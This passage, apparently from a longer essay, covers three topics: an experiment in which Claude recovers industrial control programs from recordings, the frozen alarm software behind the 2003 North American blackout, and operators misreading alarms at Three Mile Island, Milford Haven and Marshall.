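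The programs were public, so Claude might have remembered them from its training data. To test this, the researchers used altered copies of ten programs that kept their original names. The recovered programs agreed with the altered versions on 98% of held-out scans and with the originals on only 41%, which is strong evidence that Claude was working from the recordings.

### Why emergency logic is the hardest to recover

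Agreement averaged 0.94 but varied a good deal between programs. Only 25 of the 45 programs with a valid held-out test were right on every scan, and only 12 of 47 were right on every scan with the probing inputs. The recovered pulse generator agreed perfectly on the held-out test but scored 0.13 on the probing inputs.

A simple timer shows how this happens. Before the main test, Chang and Khan tried the method on three controllers they had written themselves. One contained a 1.5-second timer, which the recovered program set to 1 second. The program still matched the recording perfectly, but its agreement on held-out inputs was only 0.70. The recording set only a minimum for the delay, so any longer value would also have fitted. The same could happen with the tank. If the float switch never stays closed for more than 12 seconds during the recording, the pump never starts, and the log fits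 a delay of 15 seconds, 20 seconds or a minute equally well.

Most of the errors in the 47 programs came from branches that the recording had never exercised, such as a counter that never reached its limit. The researchers tested this explanation on the 31 programs that were imperfect on the probing inputs. New Claude sessions received the original recording and one probing recording, and wrote the programs again. On a further set of probing inputs, average agreement rose from 0.80 to 0.98 and the number of perfect programs rose from 1 to 20, so Claude had been limited mainly by missing evidence.

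This is a serious problem for infrastructure because its most important rules are often the ones that rarely act. Suppose the utility recorded the tank for a year in which nobody left the supply valve closed. A recovered program could omit DRY_TRIP, leaving the pump with no protection against running dry, and still match every scan. Even if the trip had held the pump off for one hour that year, a program without it would be right about 99.99% of the time.

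Chang and Khan could easily create the missing evidence because they had the original programs and ran them in simulation. A utility could close the valve and watch for ten seconds, but nobody should overfill a chemical reactor to find out what its controller does. Where the equipment allows it, an engineer can more safely copy the compiled program to a spare controller and feed it simulated emergencies, but still has to think of the right ones. Tracing the code has an advantage here because rung 340 is visible in an upload even if it has never acted.

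The benchmark was easier than a waterworks in other ways. Its programs were small, 30 of them shared a structure, and the recordings captured every scan without errors. A plant's historian typically stores one sample per second, so it can miss short events. The log may also lack some of the controller's inputs.

Chang and Khan did use one set of measurements from physical equipment, a water-treatment testbed with a real Siemens PLC and a partly simulated plant. From 24 hours of data, Claude recovered rules for a pump and a valve that matched the recorded commands very closely over another 64 hours (R² of 0.995 and 0.997, where 1 is a perfect match). Both did slightly better than rules the researchers had worked out by hand. But the researchers had to reconstruct the controller's true inputs, which the dataset did not include. The largest unexplained differences in normal operation occurred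 near one threshold, probably because the controller was using a signal missing from the dataset.

### Explaining and moving old code

Where the source is still readable, language models can help with the more common job of moving it to a new controller. In *Ladder Logic Translation using Large Language Models in Industrial Automation*, Ogundare, Ekpo and Wiggins (2026) translated a program from Rockwell's format, used by Allen-Bradley PLCs, to Siemens's. Their system got 396 of 437 program elements right, or about 91%, and did worst on parallel branches, at 85%. As a check, the model also describes each rung in plain language and generates a second translation from the description. The system rejects the result if the two translations differ too much.

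The test covered only one program, and 6 of its 64 rungs were translated partly wrong or not at all. An engineer who knows the old program could probably find and correct them, but the faulty rungs may look as plausible as the others to an engineer who does not. The new program therefore needs the same offline testing as one recovered by hand.

Kersting and Benndorf (2026), in *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*, designed an assistant that reads a plant's documents and answers questions about its code. The engineer controls every step that could affect the equipment. Access to those documents could make the assistant's explanations much more useful. Given only rung 340, a model can explain that M14.2 turns on after ten seconds without a signal from I0.4. With the wiring list, it could add that I0.4 is the flow switch. Any error in the list would also appear in the explanation.

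### Recovering the reason

All these methods recover a rule, or something close to it, but not the reason for it. For example, the pump on the water-treatment testbed switches off when the load on a simulated power plant rises above 352 megawatts. The recording is enough to find that threshold, but it would look the same whether an engineer had calculated the number, copied it from another plant or picked it by trial and error.

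Sometimes an engineer can work out a likely reason for a piece of logic from the code and what the staff remember. In the Automation Primer case, the engineer inferred that the technicians had abandoned the digital pulses because the PLC took at least 80 milliseconds per scan and could miss them. This fits what the employees remembered, but it is still an inference. Most of the numbers in the flow calculation had no deeper reason behind them. Although the program was a set of written rules, somebody had fitted these numbers to data by guessing at values until the calculated volume was close to the real volume in the tank.

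The nuclear industry has tried to recover rationale on a much larger scale. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Design Basis Reconstitution for Long Term Operation of Nuclear Power Plants* (2023) deals with plants that have lost part of their design basis, the information on how and why engineers designed each system as they did. Much of this information may never have belonged to the plant's owner, because designers treat their calculations as trade secrets. Operators may not notice the loss until they plan a major change, which is also when Naur expected people to notice that a program was dead.

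The agency advises limiting the work to the information the owner needs. It warns that any attempt at a "complete" reconstruction will probably fail, and reports that restoring the design basis for every system has almost always cost too much. Nuclear plants have far more systems than a waterworks, so these costs do not apply directly to a waterworks. But nuclear plants also have stricter record-keeping rules and more money, and some still could not afford to recover everything.

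An owner who cannot find the original reason can work out a new one. The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, requires companies that handle highly hazardous chemicals to keep information such as the safe upper and lower limits for temperature and pressure. If the original technical information no longer exists, OSHA lets them develop it again alongside a hazard analysis. For a reactor that must stay below 90% full, engineers could recalculate how much room the contents need to expand. They would then have a sound reason for the limit, or for a better one, even if they never learned how the designer chose 90%.

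This works only if the new analysis covers whatever the original designer was worried about. If the tank's 20-second delay was there to stagger the district's pumps, engineers could study the waves carefully and still miss that purpose, and they would find no sign of it in the tank's program or log.

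## Why did nobody notice that the alarms had stopped in the 2003 blackout?

An engineer who recovers a lost control program learns its rules, but not whether it is currently working. On 14 August 2003, the operators at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, knew what their alarms were supposed to do, but for almost an hour and a half they did not know that the alarms had stopped. By a quarter past four that afternoon, a blackout had spread from Ohio to New York and Ontario, cutting off power to about 50 million people. Parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the cost there range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

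The fullest account is the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), which draws on computer logs, recorded telephone calls and interviews with the operators.

### What the alarms were for

FirstEnergy ran its grid with GE's XA/21, an energy management system (EMS) it had used since 1995. An EMS combines SCADA measurements with alarms and analysis tools. The XA/21 raised a status alarm when a switch or breaker changed position, and a limit alarm when a measurement, such as the voltage on a line, crossed a preset value.

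The operators could also look up any measurement themselves, but there were so many, on so many screens, that they relied on the alarms to know where to look. Many control rooms have a map board, a wall diagram of every major line and power station, but FirstEnergy's did not.

### The afternoon

All the lines in this timeline carried 345,000 volts and belonged wholly or partly to FirstEnergy.

| Time | Event |
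|---|---|
| 13:31 | Eastlake 5, a large generating unit near Cleveland, trips, so the area has to import more power |
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm reaches the control room |
| 14:20 | Some EMS terminals at substations begin to fail |
| 14:27 | The Star–South Canton line touches a tree, trips and reconnects automatically |
| 14:41 | The main alarm server fails and a backup takes over |
| 14:54 | The backup fails |
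| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line touches a tree and stays off |
| 15:08 | Computer staff restart the main server, but the alarms remain frozen |
| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line touches a tree and stays off |
| 15:41 | The Star–South Canton line trips again and stays off |
| 15:42 | An operator tells the computer staff that the system is not updating |
| 16:05 | The Sammis–Star line trips and the cascade begins |
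| 16:13 | More than 500 generating units have shut down |

During this time people kept telephoning the control room about problems that the operators had not seen. At 14:32 American Electric Power (AEP), a neighbouring utility that owned the other end of the Star–South Canton line, called about the brief trip. FirstEnergy's operator had no sign of it. AEP called again at 15:19, after confirming the trip with equipment at its own substation. The operator answered that there had been no alarms and so there was no problem. Misled by FirstEnergy's missing alarms, AEP decided a minute later to treat the readings from its own working equipment as a "fluke".

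More calls came after 15:30. The operator of the Perry nuclear plant called three times about voltage spikes and warned that the plant might soon trip. FirstEnergy's control centre in Pennsylvania reported that fault recorders had gone off. At 15:41 an operator in Ohio still thought it might be "somebody else's problem", adding "but I'm not showing anything". Another call added to the confusion because a tree-trimming crew that had seen a line hit a tree named the wrong line, and the operator could see power flowing normally on that one.

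The operators recognized the problem at different times. At 15:42 one of them told the computer staff, "I think we've got something seriously sick", but the Task Force found no sign that this operator told the others right away. At about 15:45 the shift supervisor told a manager that they seemed to be losing the system. At 15:56 someone in the control room was still guessing that AEP "must have lost some major stuff". FirstEnergy never declared an emergency.

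The layout of the control centre made it harder to combine the clues. The operator responsible for voltages sat across the hall from those responsible for the lines, and each desk kept its own handwritten log. The western desk's log gives 14:14 as the time the alarms were lost, while the eastern desk's log gives 15:45 as the time the loss was discovered. The western operator may have written that entry later, using the time of the last alarm. If not, only that operator knew from the start that the alarms had stopped.

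### What the computer staff knew

Each failure of a terminal or server automatically paged FirstEnergy's computer support staff, so they knew about the trouble well before the operators did. By 14:54 they were working on the servers. According to the Task Force, the support staff would have known that losing both servers meant losing the alarms. The investigators found no indication that the staff told the control room, either when they began work or when they finished.

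At 15:08 FirstEnergy's computer staff completed a "warm" reboot, which restarts a single computer. After it, the alarm process was running but stuck. The start-up checks showed every expected process running, so the staff believed they had fixed the problem. Nobody asked an operator whether alarms were coming in, which would have been the quickest way to find out. FirstEnergy later said that its computer staff did not know about the alarm failure until the operator's call at 15:42.

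The staff then discussed a "cold" reboot, which shuts down and restarts the entire EMS. The operators decided against it because they considered the grid too precarious to lose what remained of the system for an unknown time. This was reasonable given what they knew, but only a cold reboot would have worked. FirstEnergy learned this from GE late that evening and did a cold reboot early the next morning. Attempts to restart the two servers between 15:46 and 15:59 that afternoon may have made things worse. With both servers down, screens that normally refreshed in one to three seconds could take up to 59 seconds.

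### The regional coordinator's idle software

The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) was responsible for monitoring the regional grid, including FirstEnergy's part. Its main tools were a state estimator and a contingency analysis. A state estimator combines measurements with a mathematical model to estimate voltages and power flows throughout the grid. The contingency analysis uses those estimates to calculate what would overload if one more line or generator failed.

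At about 12:15 the state estimator produced a result with too large an error because its model still included a line in Indiana that had gone out of service. An analyst turned off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes, corrected the model, and got a good result by running the estimator manually at 13:00. The analyst then forgot to turn the trigger back on and went to lunch. The estimator sat idle until an engineer noticed at about 14:40.

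When MISO's staff restarted the estimator, it failed again because another line, Stuart–Atlanta in southern Ohio, had tripped at 14:02. An engineer suspected this line, but a MISO operator checked a schedule of outages and wrongly said it was in service. Another twenty minutes passed before they telephoned the neighbouring coordinator, PJM, which confirmed the trip. The estimator and contingency analysis were fully working again at 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade.

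Losing the Stuart–Atlanta line had almost no electrical effect on FirstEnergy's grid and mattered only because it kept MISO from seeing the danger. Harding–Chamberlin tripped at 15:05, and Hanna–Juniper tripped 26 minutes later. Between the two trips, a working contingency analysis could have shown that losing Hanna–Juniper would cause an overload.

MISO did receive an alarm when the breakers on the Harding–Chamberlin line opened. The alarm identified the breakers but not the line, which operators had to look up separately. They did not learn that the line had tripped until that evening.

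### How two processes froze the alarms

GE explained the software fault in The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug*. XA/21's alarm-handling code was about a million lines long. Two of its processes shared a data structure that only one should have been able to write to at a time. A coding error let both write at once, which corrupted the data and sent the alarm process into an infinite loop.

Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which process acts first. GE did not describe the data structure, but a simple list of alarms shows how such a fault can happen. Suppose the program stores each alarm in a numbered slot, along with the number of the next slot to read, and the list ends at slot 6.

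| Step | Process A | Process B | Order of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds that slot 7 is free | | 5, 6, end |
| 2 | | Also finds that slot 7 is free | 5, 6, end |
| 3 | Stores its alarm in slot 7 and links slot 6 to it | | 5, 6, 7, end |
| 4 | | Overwrites slot 7 with its own alarm and links the last slot to slot 7 | 5, 6, 7, 7, 7, … |

By step 4 the last slot is slot 7, so B links slot 7 to itself. Any process that reads the list will then loop on slot 7 forever. If A had finished before B started, B would have used slot 8 without any error. The usual protection is a lock, which makes B wait until A has finished.

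New measurements kept arriving while the alarm process was stuck, and they overflowed its input buffers (the memory that holds data waiting for a process). The main server failed at 14:41. The Task Force could not say whether the stuck process, a backlog of data for the remote terminals or both had brought it down. The EMS then moved the server's programs to the backup, as its designers intended. A backup is good protection against a broken computer, but the alarm process was still stuck after the move, and the backup failed 13 minutes later.

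About half a dozen GE employees worked with FirstEnergy and outside consultants to find the error. They reproduced it in GE's Florida laboratory about eight weeks after the blackout by adding delays to the code while feeding it alarms. The delays lengthened the period in which the two processes could collide, which was normally only a few milliseconds. In the example, B has to look for a free slot between A's first step and its third. This will hardly ever happen if the interval between those steps is a thousandth of a second, but an engineer who stretches it to a full second can produce collisions easily.

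Mike Unum, a manager at GE Energy, told The Register that XA/21 had run for more than three million hours across all its users, or over 340 years, without this fault appearing. He doubted that more testing would have found it. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, objected that makers of critical systems were ignoring a large body of research on robust software. Both views can be right, because ordinary testing is a poor way to find an error that depends on millisecond timing. That is a good reason to design shared data so that two processes can never write to it at the same time.

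### Why silence looked like a quiet afternoon

An alarm system produces a message only when something goes wrong, so a lack of new alarms could mean either that the grid is healthy or that the alarm processor has failed. FirstEnergy's energy management system had no function to notify operators if the alarms themselves failed.

How suspicious silence should be depends on how often alarms normally arrive. If they come at random at an average rate of $\lambda$, the chance of hearing none for a time $t$ while the system is working is

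$$P(\text{no alarms}) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

In a control room that averages one alarm a minute, ten minutes without an alarm would happen by chance about once in 22,000 times. In one that averages two an hour, the chance is 72%, so ten quiet minutes would be normal. These figures are only a rough guide because real alarms come in bursts. But a large generator had just tripped and voltages were sagging, so the longer the silence lasted, the less plausible it should have seemed.

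FirstEnergy's operators knew that alarms could fail but had no routine for checking them. Staff told the investigators that the alarms had failed before, though not in this way, and one said it was not unusual for them to be slow or stop completely.

Other parts of the EMS worked well enough to look normal. The system kept collecting correct measurements and sending them to AEP and MISO. While the servers were down, the paper charts in the control room kept scrolling, but each pen drew a flat line at the last valid value. The Task Force found no sign that any operator noticed or reported the failed charts.

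A heartbeat signal removes the ambiguity. The alarm process sends a short message every few seconds to show that it is working. A separate device, called a watchdog, restarts a timer each time a message arrives. If none arrives for, say, 30 seconds, the timer runs out and a horn sounds. This timer is much like the one that delays the pump in the tank example, except that it runs out because a signal is missing.

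A poorly designed heartbeat would have missed the fault that day. At 15:08 the start-up checks showed that the alarm process was running, because a process stuck in an infinite loop is still running. The process should send its heartbeat only after it has finished handling an event. Better still, the watchdog could create a test event every minute and check that the alarm reaches the operator's screen. The watchdog also needs its own computer, because both alarm servers eventually failed.

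A watchdog like this could have sounded by about 14:16, giving the operators almost 50 minutes to prepare before the Harding–Chamberlin line tripped. They could have checked the lines by opening the important screens one by one, which is slow but possible.

### How much of the blackout was the software's fault?

The software did not make any of the lines trip. Harding–Chamberlin was carrying only 44% of its rated load when it touched a tree, and Hanna–Juniper 88%. The investigators concluded that the trees were too tall, although hot, heavily loaded lines do sag. Near where Star–South Canton failed, they found evidence that someone had recently removed a fourteen-year-old tree from the middle of the strip that FirstEnergy was supposed to keep clear. FirstEnergy cleared its lines every five years, which was normal for the industry, but a study for the investigation concluded that the industry's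 normal practices were not good enough.

The Task Force grouped the causes under four headings: inadequate tree trimming, FirstEnergy's failure to understand the weaknesses of its own grid around Cleveland and Akron, its operators' poor awareness of the state of the grid, and the lack of effective help from MISO and other regional organisations. Under the second heading, FirstEnergy had not studied what would happen if several parts of the grid failed together, and its voltage limits did not reflect what the grid needed to stay stable. The alarm failure came under the third.

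FirstEnergy also had its own contingency analysis, which was probably running that afternoon, but no one consulted it. The automatic version had given trouble since 1995, so operators and engineers were supposed to run the analysis by hand whenever they had doubts about the grid, and without alarms they had few.

Working alarms would have shown the operators at 15:05 that they had lost a major line, giving them an hour to prevent the cascade. The investigators calculated that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05 would have been enough. That was about an eighth of FirstEnergy's load at the time. Cutting it would have been a drastic decision, but it would have caused a far smaller blackout than the one that followed.

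It is less certain that the operators would have decided to cut demand. By 15:45 they knew that the alarms had failed and that the grid was in trouble, but they did not cut any demand in the next twenty minutes. They had learned mostly on the job, without simulators or formal training for emergencies. Some other utilities had equipment that automatically disconnects customers when voltage falls too far, but theirs did not. Their response in those twenty confused minutes is limited evidence of what they would have done in an hour with working alarms, but it suggests that a watchdog alone might not have prevented the blackout.

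Three lines had tripped after touching trees, but Sammis–Star, the line whose loss started the cascade, tripped because of an overload. The lines still in service were carrying much more than their usual load, and Sammis–Star's relay measured a high current at a low voltage, which usually means a short circuit. The relay tripped the line even though there was no short circuit. Over the next few minutes, relays on other lines did the same and spread the blackout far beyond Ohio. The relays followed rules that protection engineers knew well, but in these conditions the rules could not distinguish an overload from a short circuit.

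Even the limit for the Sammis–Star line was in dispute, with FirstEnergy using an emergency rating of 1,310 megavolt-amperes (a measure of how much power a line can carry) while AEP, MISO and PJM used 1,076. When PJM warned at 15:56 that the line was over its emergency limit, FirstEnergy could not confirm it, possibly in part because of the different ratings. The investigators could not determine when or why the ratings had changed, so the reason for this threshold had been lost even though everyone could read the number.

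The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), which wrote the grid's reliability rules, argued in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) that the blackout was caused by the decisions and failures of people and organisations, not by inanimate events such as an alarm processor failing or a tree touching a line. This is sensible when assigning responsibility, because organisations can change what they do. It is less helpful for understanding how the operators came to be so wrong about their grid, which cannot be explained without the frozen alarm process.

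### Known rules, hidden state

The operators knew what should trigger an alarm, but not what state the alarm system was in. In Creel's terms, they lacked run transparency. Reading the source code would not have helped them that afternoon, because the same code had worked in the morning.

GE's engineers had a different problem. They had all the code and knew what it was meant to do, but they didn't know that two of its processes could conflict. This is closer to a lack of structural transparency. Specialists with full access took about eight weeks to find the cause, which was a specific error that could be corrected.

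The Task Force found that some grid companies regarded their energy management system (EMS) as a "black box", a device "whose workings are not understood by or accessible to its user", and had therefore left it off the list of systems to check for security risks. At some companies, the support staff could not diagnose faults in the EMS because they lacked tools, documentation or skills. People now use the same phrase to criticise neural networks, but the EMS programs were conventional software that engineers had written line by line.

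The case is strong evidence that written rules alone do not let operators see what automation is doing. It does not show that rules are as hard to understand as a trained network, because a learned controller on the same servers could have frozen in the same way, and its operators would have needed the same watchdog. A single failure of monitoring software, famous because it ended so badly, also cannot show how often such failures happen. FirstEnergy's earlier alarm failures suggest that less dramatic cases were more common.

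### What changed afterwards

GE sent a correction to every XA/21 customer, more than 100 utilities, along with a tool for repairing damaged alarm logs. FirstEnergy installed GE's fixes and brought forward its plans to replace XA/21 with a system from the French company Areva, according to CRN's *Software Bug Blamed For Blackout Alarm Failure*.

In February 2004 NERC ordered FirstEnergy to run a full contingency analysis automatically every ten minutes and to write new procedures for communication in the control room. It also required at least five days of emergency training a year for grid operators across North America. The Task Force recommended that computer staff at FirstEnergy and MISO make no change affecting the monitoring tools without the operators' knowledge and consent. This recommendation would have covered both the repairs made at FirstEnergy without telling the operators and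 the trigger that someone at MISO forgot to turn back on.

BTW Media, in an undated article, reports that FirstEnergy introduced such a procedure, took part in a joint drill and developed a way to cut demand quickly. It also notes that no results from later drills or tests of the backup systems are public, so outsiders cannot judge how well these changes would work in a similar emergency. The reliability standards were voluntary in 2003, but Congress and federal regulators later made them mandatory.

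A specific rule about failed alarms took much longer. NERC was still revising the wording in December 2015, more than twelve years after the blackout, and planned to give companies another 18 months to comply after regulators approved it (*Consideration of Comments*, 2015). The resulting standard, *TOP-010-1*, requires grid operators to have a monitor that notifies them when their alarm processor fails. It does not specify how the monitor should detect a failure, and a monitor that checked only whether the alarm process was running would have missed the fault at FirstEnergy.

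## Why do operators misread alarms that are working?

A monitor that detects a failed alarm processor does not help when the alarms work but people draw the wrong conclusion from them. This happened in three thoroughly investigated accidents: the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, the explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales in 1994, and the oil spill from a pipeline at Marshall, Michigan, in 2010.

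### One fault, many alarms

Suppose the water utility adds a few alarms to its tank, and somebody again leaves the valve on the pump's supply pipe closed.

| Time after the pump starts | Alarm | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | Pump tripped | DRY_TRIP is on |
| 1 minute | Tank not filling | TANK_LOW is on and PUMP is off |
| 40 minutes | Tank nearly empty | A second, lower float switch has closed |
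| 45 minutes | Low pressure in the district | Pressure is below a set limit |

These rules are easy to understand, but a flow switch jammed in the off position would set off the same four alarms in the same order, and so would a broken pump. Each rule runs from a condition to a message, while the operator has to work backwards from the messages to a cause. If several causes produce the same messages, knowing every rule isn't enough to identify the cause.

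Larger plants also produce more alarms. If one blown fuse stops 20 pumps with four alarms each, the operator gets 80 alarms, and none of them is about the fuse. Engineers give each alarm a priority so that operators can deal with the most urgent first, but this works only if few alarms have the top priority. Operators can also easily miss a new alarm among fifty standing alarms, which stay on for days because their causes are harmless or awaiting repair.

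### The valve light at Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island's second reactor stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it, as its designers intended. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons of cooling water escaped, more than a third of what the system held. The operators could have stopped the leak by closing a backup valve, but they did not know about it.

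The control panel had a light for the relief valve that was on only while the control system was sending power to open the valve. As long as the valve worked, it was closed whenever the light was off. That morning, the light went out but the valve stayed open.

The light followed a simpler rule than the tank's pump, but the operators misunderstood it. They thought it showed the valve's position, when it showed only the command sent to the valve, so they did not know the valve's state. A temperature sensor on the outlet pipe read high, which could have corrected them, but the valve had been leaking before the accident and they were used to high readings. They also cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water, because a level gauge made the cooling system appear too full.

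The alarms were little help. More than 100 went off in the first few minutes, and the printer that listed them fell more than two hours behind. One shift supervisor testified that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit in the control room. Operators also testified that a maintenance tag had covered the indicator light of an emergency feedwater valve.

### Milford Haven and the benchmark rates

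On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven. Staff tried to keep one unit running, but the unit exploded about five hours later. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, investigated. According to its report, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, one control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing into a vessel but could not get out, and eventually a pipe failed in the flare system, which burns off waste gas.

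As at Three Mile Island, the operators did not know the state of one valve. They could have inferred it by comparing the flows into and out of the vessel, but HSE found that the screens gave no overview of the process and that there were too many alarms. In the 10.7 minutes before the explosion, two operators received 275 alarms, one every 2.3 seconds. Of the 2,040 alarms in the system, 87% were high priority, although many only gave information.

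Three documents written after the explosion now set benchmarks for alarm systems. EEMUA 191 is a guide from an industry body, the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, and EEMUA (2024) is its fourth edition. ISA-18.2 is an American standard, and IEC 62682 is its international counterpart, which IEC (2022) revised. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, all three give an average of 12 new alarms an hour as the most an operator can manage over the long term.

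An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can deal with them. IChemE's *Lead process safety metrics*, a guide from the Institution of Chemical Engineers that draws on EEMUA 191 and ISA-18.2, gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example. The flood ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers*, from a maker of control systems, lists typical targets, three of which apply to these accidents:

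| Measure | Typical target | Accident |
|---|---|---|
| Most new alarms in ten minutes, per operator | 10 | Milford Haven: about 257 between two operators |
| Share of alarms with high priority | about 5% | Milford Haven: 87% |
| Alarms active for more than 24 hours | fewer than 5 | Three Mile Island: at least 52 lit at any time |

The figure of 257 is the ten-minute equivalent of 275 alarms in 10.7 minutes. It is almost 26 times the limit for one operator. Even if the two operators had split the alarms evenly, each would have had nearly 13 times the limit. The Three Mile Island comparison is less exact, because some of the 52 alarms may have been on for less than a day.

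Better alarm priorities would have made a large difference. If the 275 alarms were typical of the system, about 239 of them had high priority. If only the recommended 5% had been high priority, there would have been about 14, or one every 47 seconds, which two people could at least have read.

An average alarm rate can hide a flood. A target of 12 alarms an hour on average allows 288 a day, so a control room could receive 275 in eleven minutes and still meet it if the rest of the day was quiet. *EEMUA 191 implications of revision 3 on KPIs* describes an improvement in the guide's third edition, which measures normal operation and upsets separately. For upsets, it averages the alarm counts from each day's worst ten minutes over the month. A month with one peak of 257 alarms and 29 daily peaks of three would still score only about 11.

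These benchmarks are rules of thumb that, according to Chemical Engineering, rest largely on the practical experience of companies on the committees. A guest on Chemical Processing's podcast *Unlocking Effective Alarm Management* objects that they are far below what research shows people can handle, and that ten low-priority alarms are less demanding than ten emergencies. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* describes a study that gives this some support, having found no effect on performance below ten alarms in ten minutes. A second phase tested refinery operators and pipeline controllers for an hour at rates of 15 to 30. The critics may well be right that ten is too strict, but that would not change the verdict on Milford Haven, where even half the alarms would be more than four times the highest rate in that experiment.

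The refinery was not an unusual case. *Chemical Engineering* reports that peaks above 250 alarms in ten minutes are common in badly performing systems. *Lessons in alarm management for well operations* (2024), published by the International Association of Oil & Gas Producers (IOGP), still lists alarm overload among the industry's problems.

The largest recent set of measurements comes from ships. MarineLink's *Research Shows Alarm Overload is Undermining Safety at Sea* reports that Lloyd's Register, which certifies ships, analyzed 40 million alarms. Fewer than half of the vessels met a benchmark of under 30 alarms an hour, which is two and a half times the benchmark of 12 an hour for plants. The worst peak was 4,691 alarms in ten minutes, or nearly eight a second. Some crews coped by silencing alarms without acknowledging them or by physically bypassing the circuits. A ship's engine room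 has fewer staff than a refinery, so these rates may not apply to control rooms on land, but they are evidence that alarm floods did not end in the 1990s.

### Seventeen hours at Marshall

The spill at Marshall involved far fewer alarms, and the staff discussed them at length. Enbridge owned the pipeline, Line 6B, and controlled it from Edmonton in Canada. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), draws on control-system data, recorded conversations and interviews.

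| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 July, 17:58 | The pipe ruptures near Marshall during a planned shutdown |
| 18:03 | A leak alarm appears, then clears within minutes |
| 21:25 | A resident calls 911 about a strong smell |
| 26 July, 04:04 | Staff restart the line, and leak alarms return eight minutes later |
| 05:03 | Staff shut the line down |
| 07:20 | Staff restart the line again, with more leak alarms |
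| 07:52 | Staff shut the line down |
| 10:16 | A regional manager sees no need to send someone to look |
| 11:17 | A gas utility worker telephones to report oil in a creek |

In the first five minutes after the rupture, the operator received at least 11 alarms, just enough to count as an alarm flood. All of them were signs of the rupture. But the operator was also shutting down the line, which normally causes odd pressures, and Enbridge's system used the same sound for every alarm.

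The leak alarm came from software called the Material Balance System, which compared the flow it expected with the flow that the meters measured. In simplified form, it calculated

$$\text{imbalance} = V_{\text{in}} - V_{\text{out}} - \Delta V_{\text{line}}$$

where $V_{\text{in}}$ and $V_{\text{out}}$ are the volumes of oil entering and leaving a section of pipe, and $\Delta V_{\text{line}}$ is the change in how much oil the section holds. If the imbalance over 5 minutes, 20 minutes or 2 hours was above a threshold, an alarm sounded. The 5-minute alarm indicated the largest leaks.

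The last term causes trouble when pressure falls so low that some of the oil turns to vapour, which pipeline staff call column separation. Pumps can then push in a lot of oil that only fills the gap left by the vapour, so little comes out at the far end even though nothing is leaking. The software was designed for a pipe full of liquid and could not estimate the size of the gap. Under Enbridge's procedure, staff therefore treated the software as unreliable whenever it showed vapour in the line.

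However, a rupture can also produce signs of column separation, as the NTSB explains, because oil escaping through the hole leaves a gap. Enbridge's procedure therefore gave staff more reason to distrust the leak alarm as the pipe lost more oil.

On each of the first two shifts, the specialist who interpreted these alarms blamed column separation. When the first alarm cleared, the operators stopped worrying about the low pressure. But the alarm always cleared after a shutdown because no oil was flowing, whether or not the pipe was intact. The software's specialists knew this, though neither their procedures nor the control room's mentioned it. At least one of the operators and one of the shift leads had no training in using the software. The control room staff at Marshall therefore knew that the leak alarm existed but didn't know part of its human-written rule, which kept them from learning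 the state of the pipe.

### Was column separation a reasonable guess?

It was a natural first guess. Richard Kuprewicz, a pipeline safety expert, estimated in Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice* that 99 out of 100 leak alarms are false. If so, an observation ten times as likely with a rupture as without one raises the probability of a rupture from 1% to only about 9%. A second, equally strong and independent observation would raise it to about 50%. The factor of ten is made up, but the calculation shows how a sensible person could see one worrying sign and still believe the usual explanation.

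The staff had several such signs. Column separation mostly occurs on high ground, but the land around Marshall was fairly flat. Line 6B had produced only three alarms attributed to column separation in the previous year, none of them near Marshall, so the 99% figure was a poor guide to this alarm. During the first restart, pressure just beyond the Marshall pumping station never rose above 3 pounds per square inch. The shift lead had estimated that filling the gap would take 20 minutes. After almost an hour, the operator was pumping about 396,000 gallons an hour into the line, but only 71,062 gallons had arrived.

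That operator had considered a leak, telling a colleague at the receiving terminal that either the line had drained "or else I'm leaking". After the second restart the operator added, "Something about this feels wrong." The terminal operator had also suggested a leak, but the specialist dismissed it. Later the regional manager argued that if the pipe had ruptured, someone would have noticed the smell and called. Residents had been calling 911 since the previous evening, but nobody had passed the calls on to Enbridge. As in the Ohio control room in 2003, people took the lack of warnings as a sign that nothing was wrong.

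The two restarts pumped about 683,000 gallons into the broken pipe, 81% of the total spill. By 2012 the clean-up had cost more than $767 million.

### Design and training

One could object that all three accidents were failures of display design or training and had nothing to do with opacity. The investigators give this objection plenty of support. The NTSB names inadequate training as part of the probable cause at Marshall. Enbridge trained its operators individually although they worked in teams, and its simulators did not include leak alarms from the Material Balance System. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had researchers study how far control-room design, training and procedures had caused the operators' errors at Three Mile Island.

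But poor design and training explain why the operators lacked knowledge, and Burrell lists lack of skill as one of the sources of opacity.

The objection is stronger as a point about remedies, because the missing knowledge would have been easy to supply. Engineers could have fitted the relief valve with a position sensor, and Enbridge could have taught every operator that a rupture looks like column separation. Opacity also doesn't explain every mistake at Marshall. By five in the morning the staff had enough evidence to suspect a rupture, and they failed to act on it largely because of poor judgement and teamwork.

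More training would not have fully solved the problem, though. The operator on duty at the time of the rupture had 29 years' experience, and the specialist who called the later alarms false had spent 20 years as an operator. Enbridge staff in Edmonton had also made the same mistake in 1991, when they attributed signs of a rupture in Minnesota to column separation and faulty instruments, and kept pumping for more than an hour.

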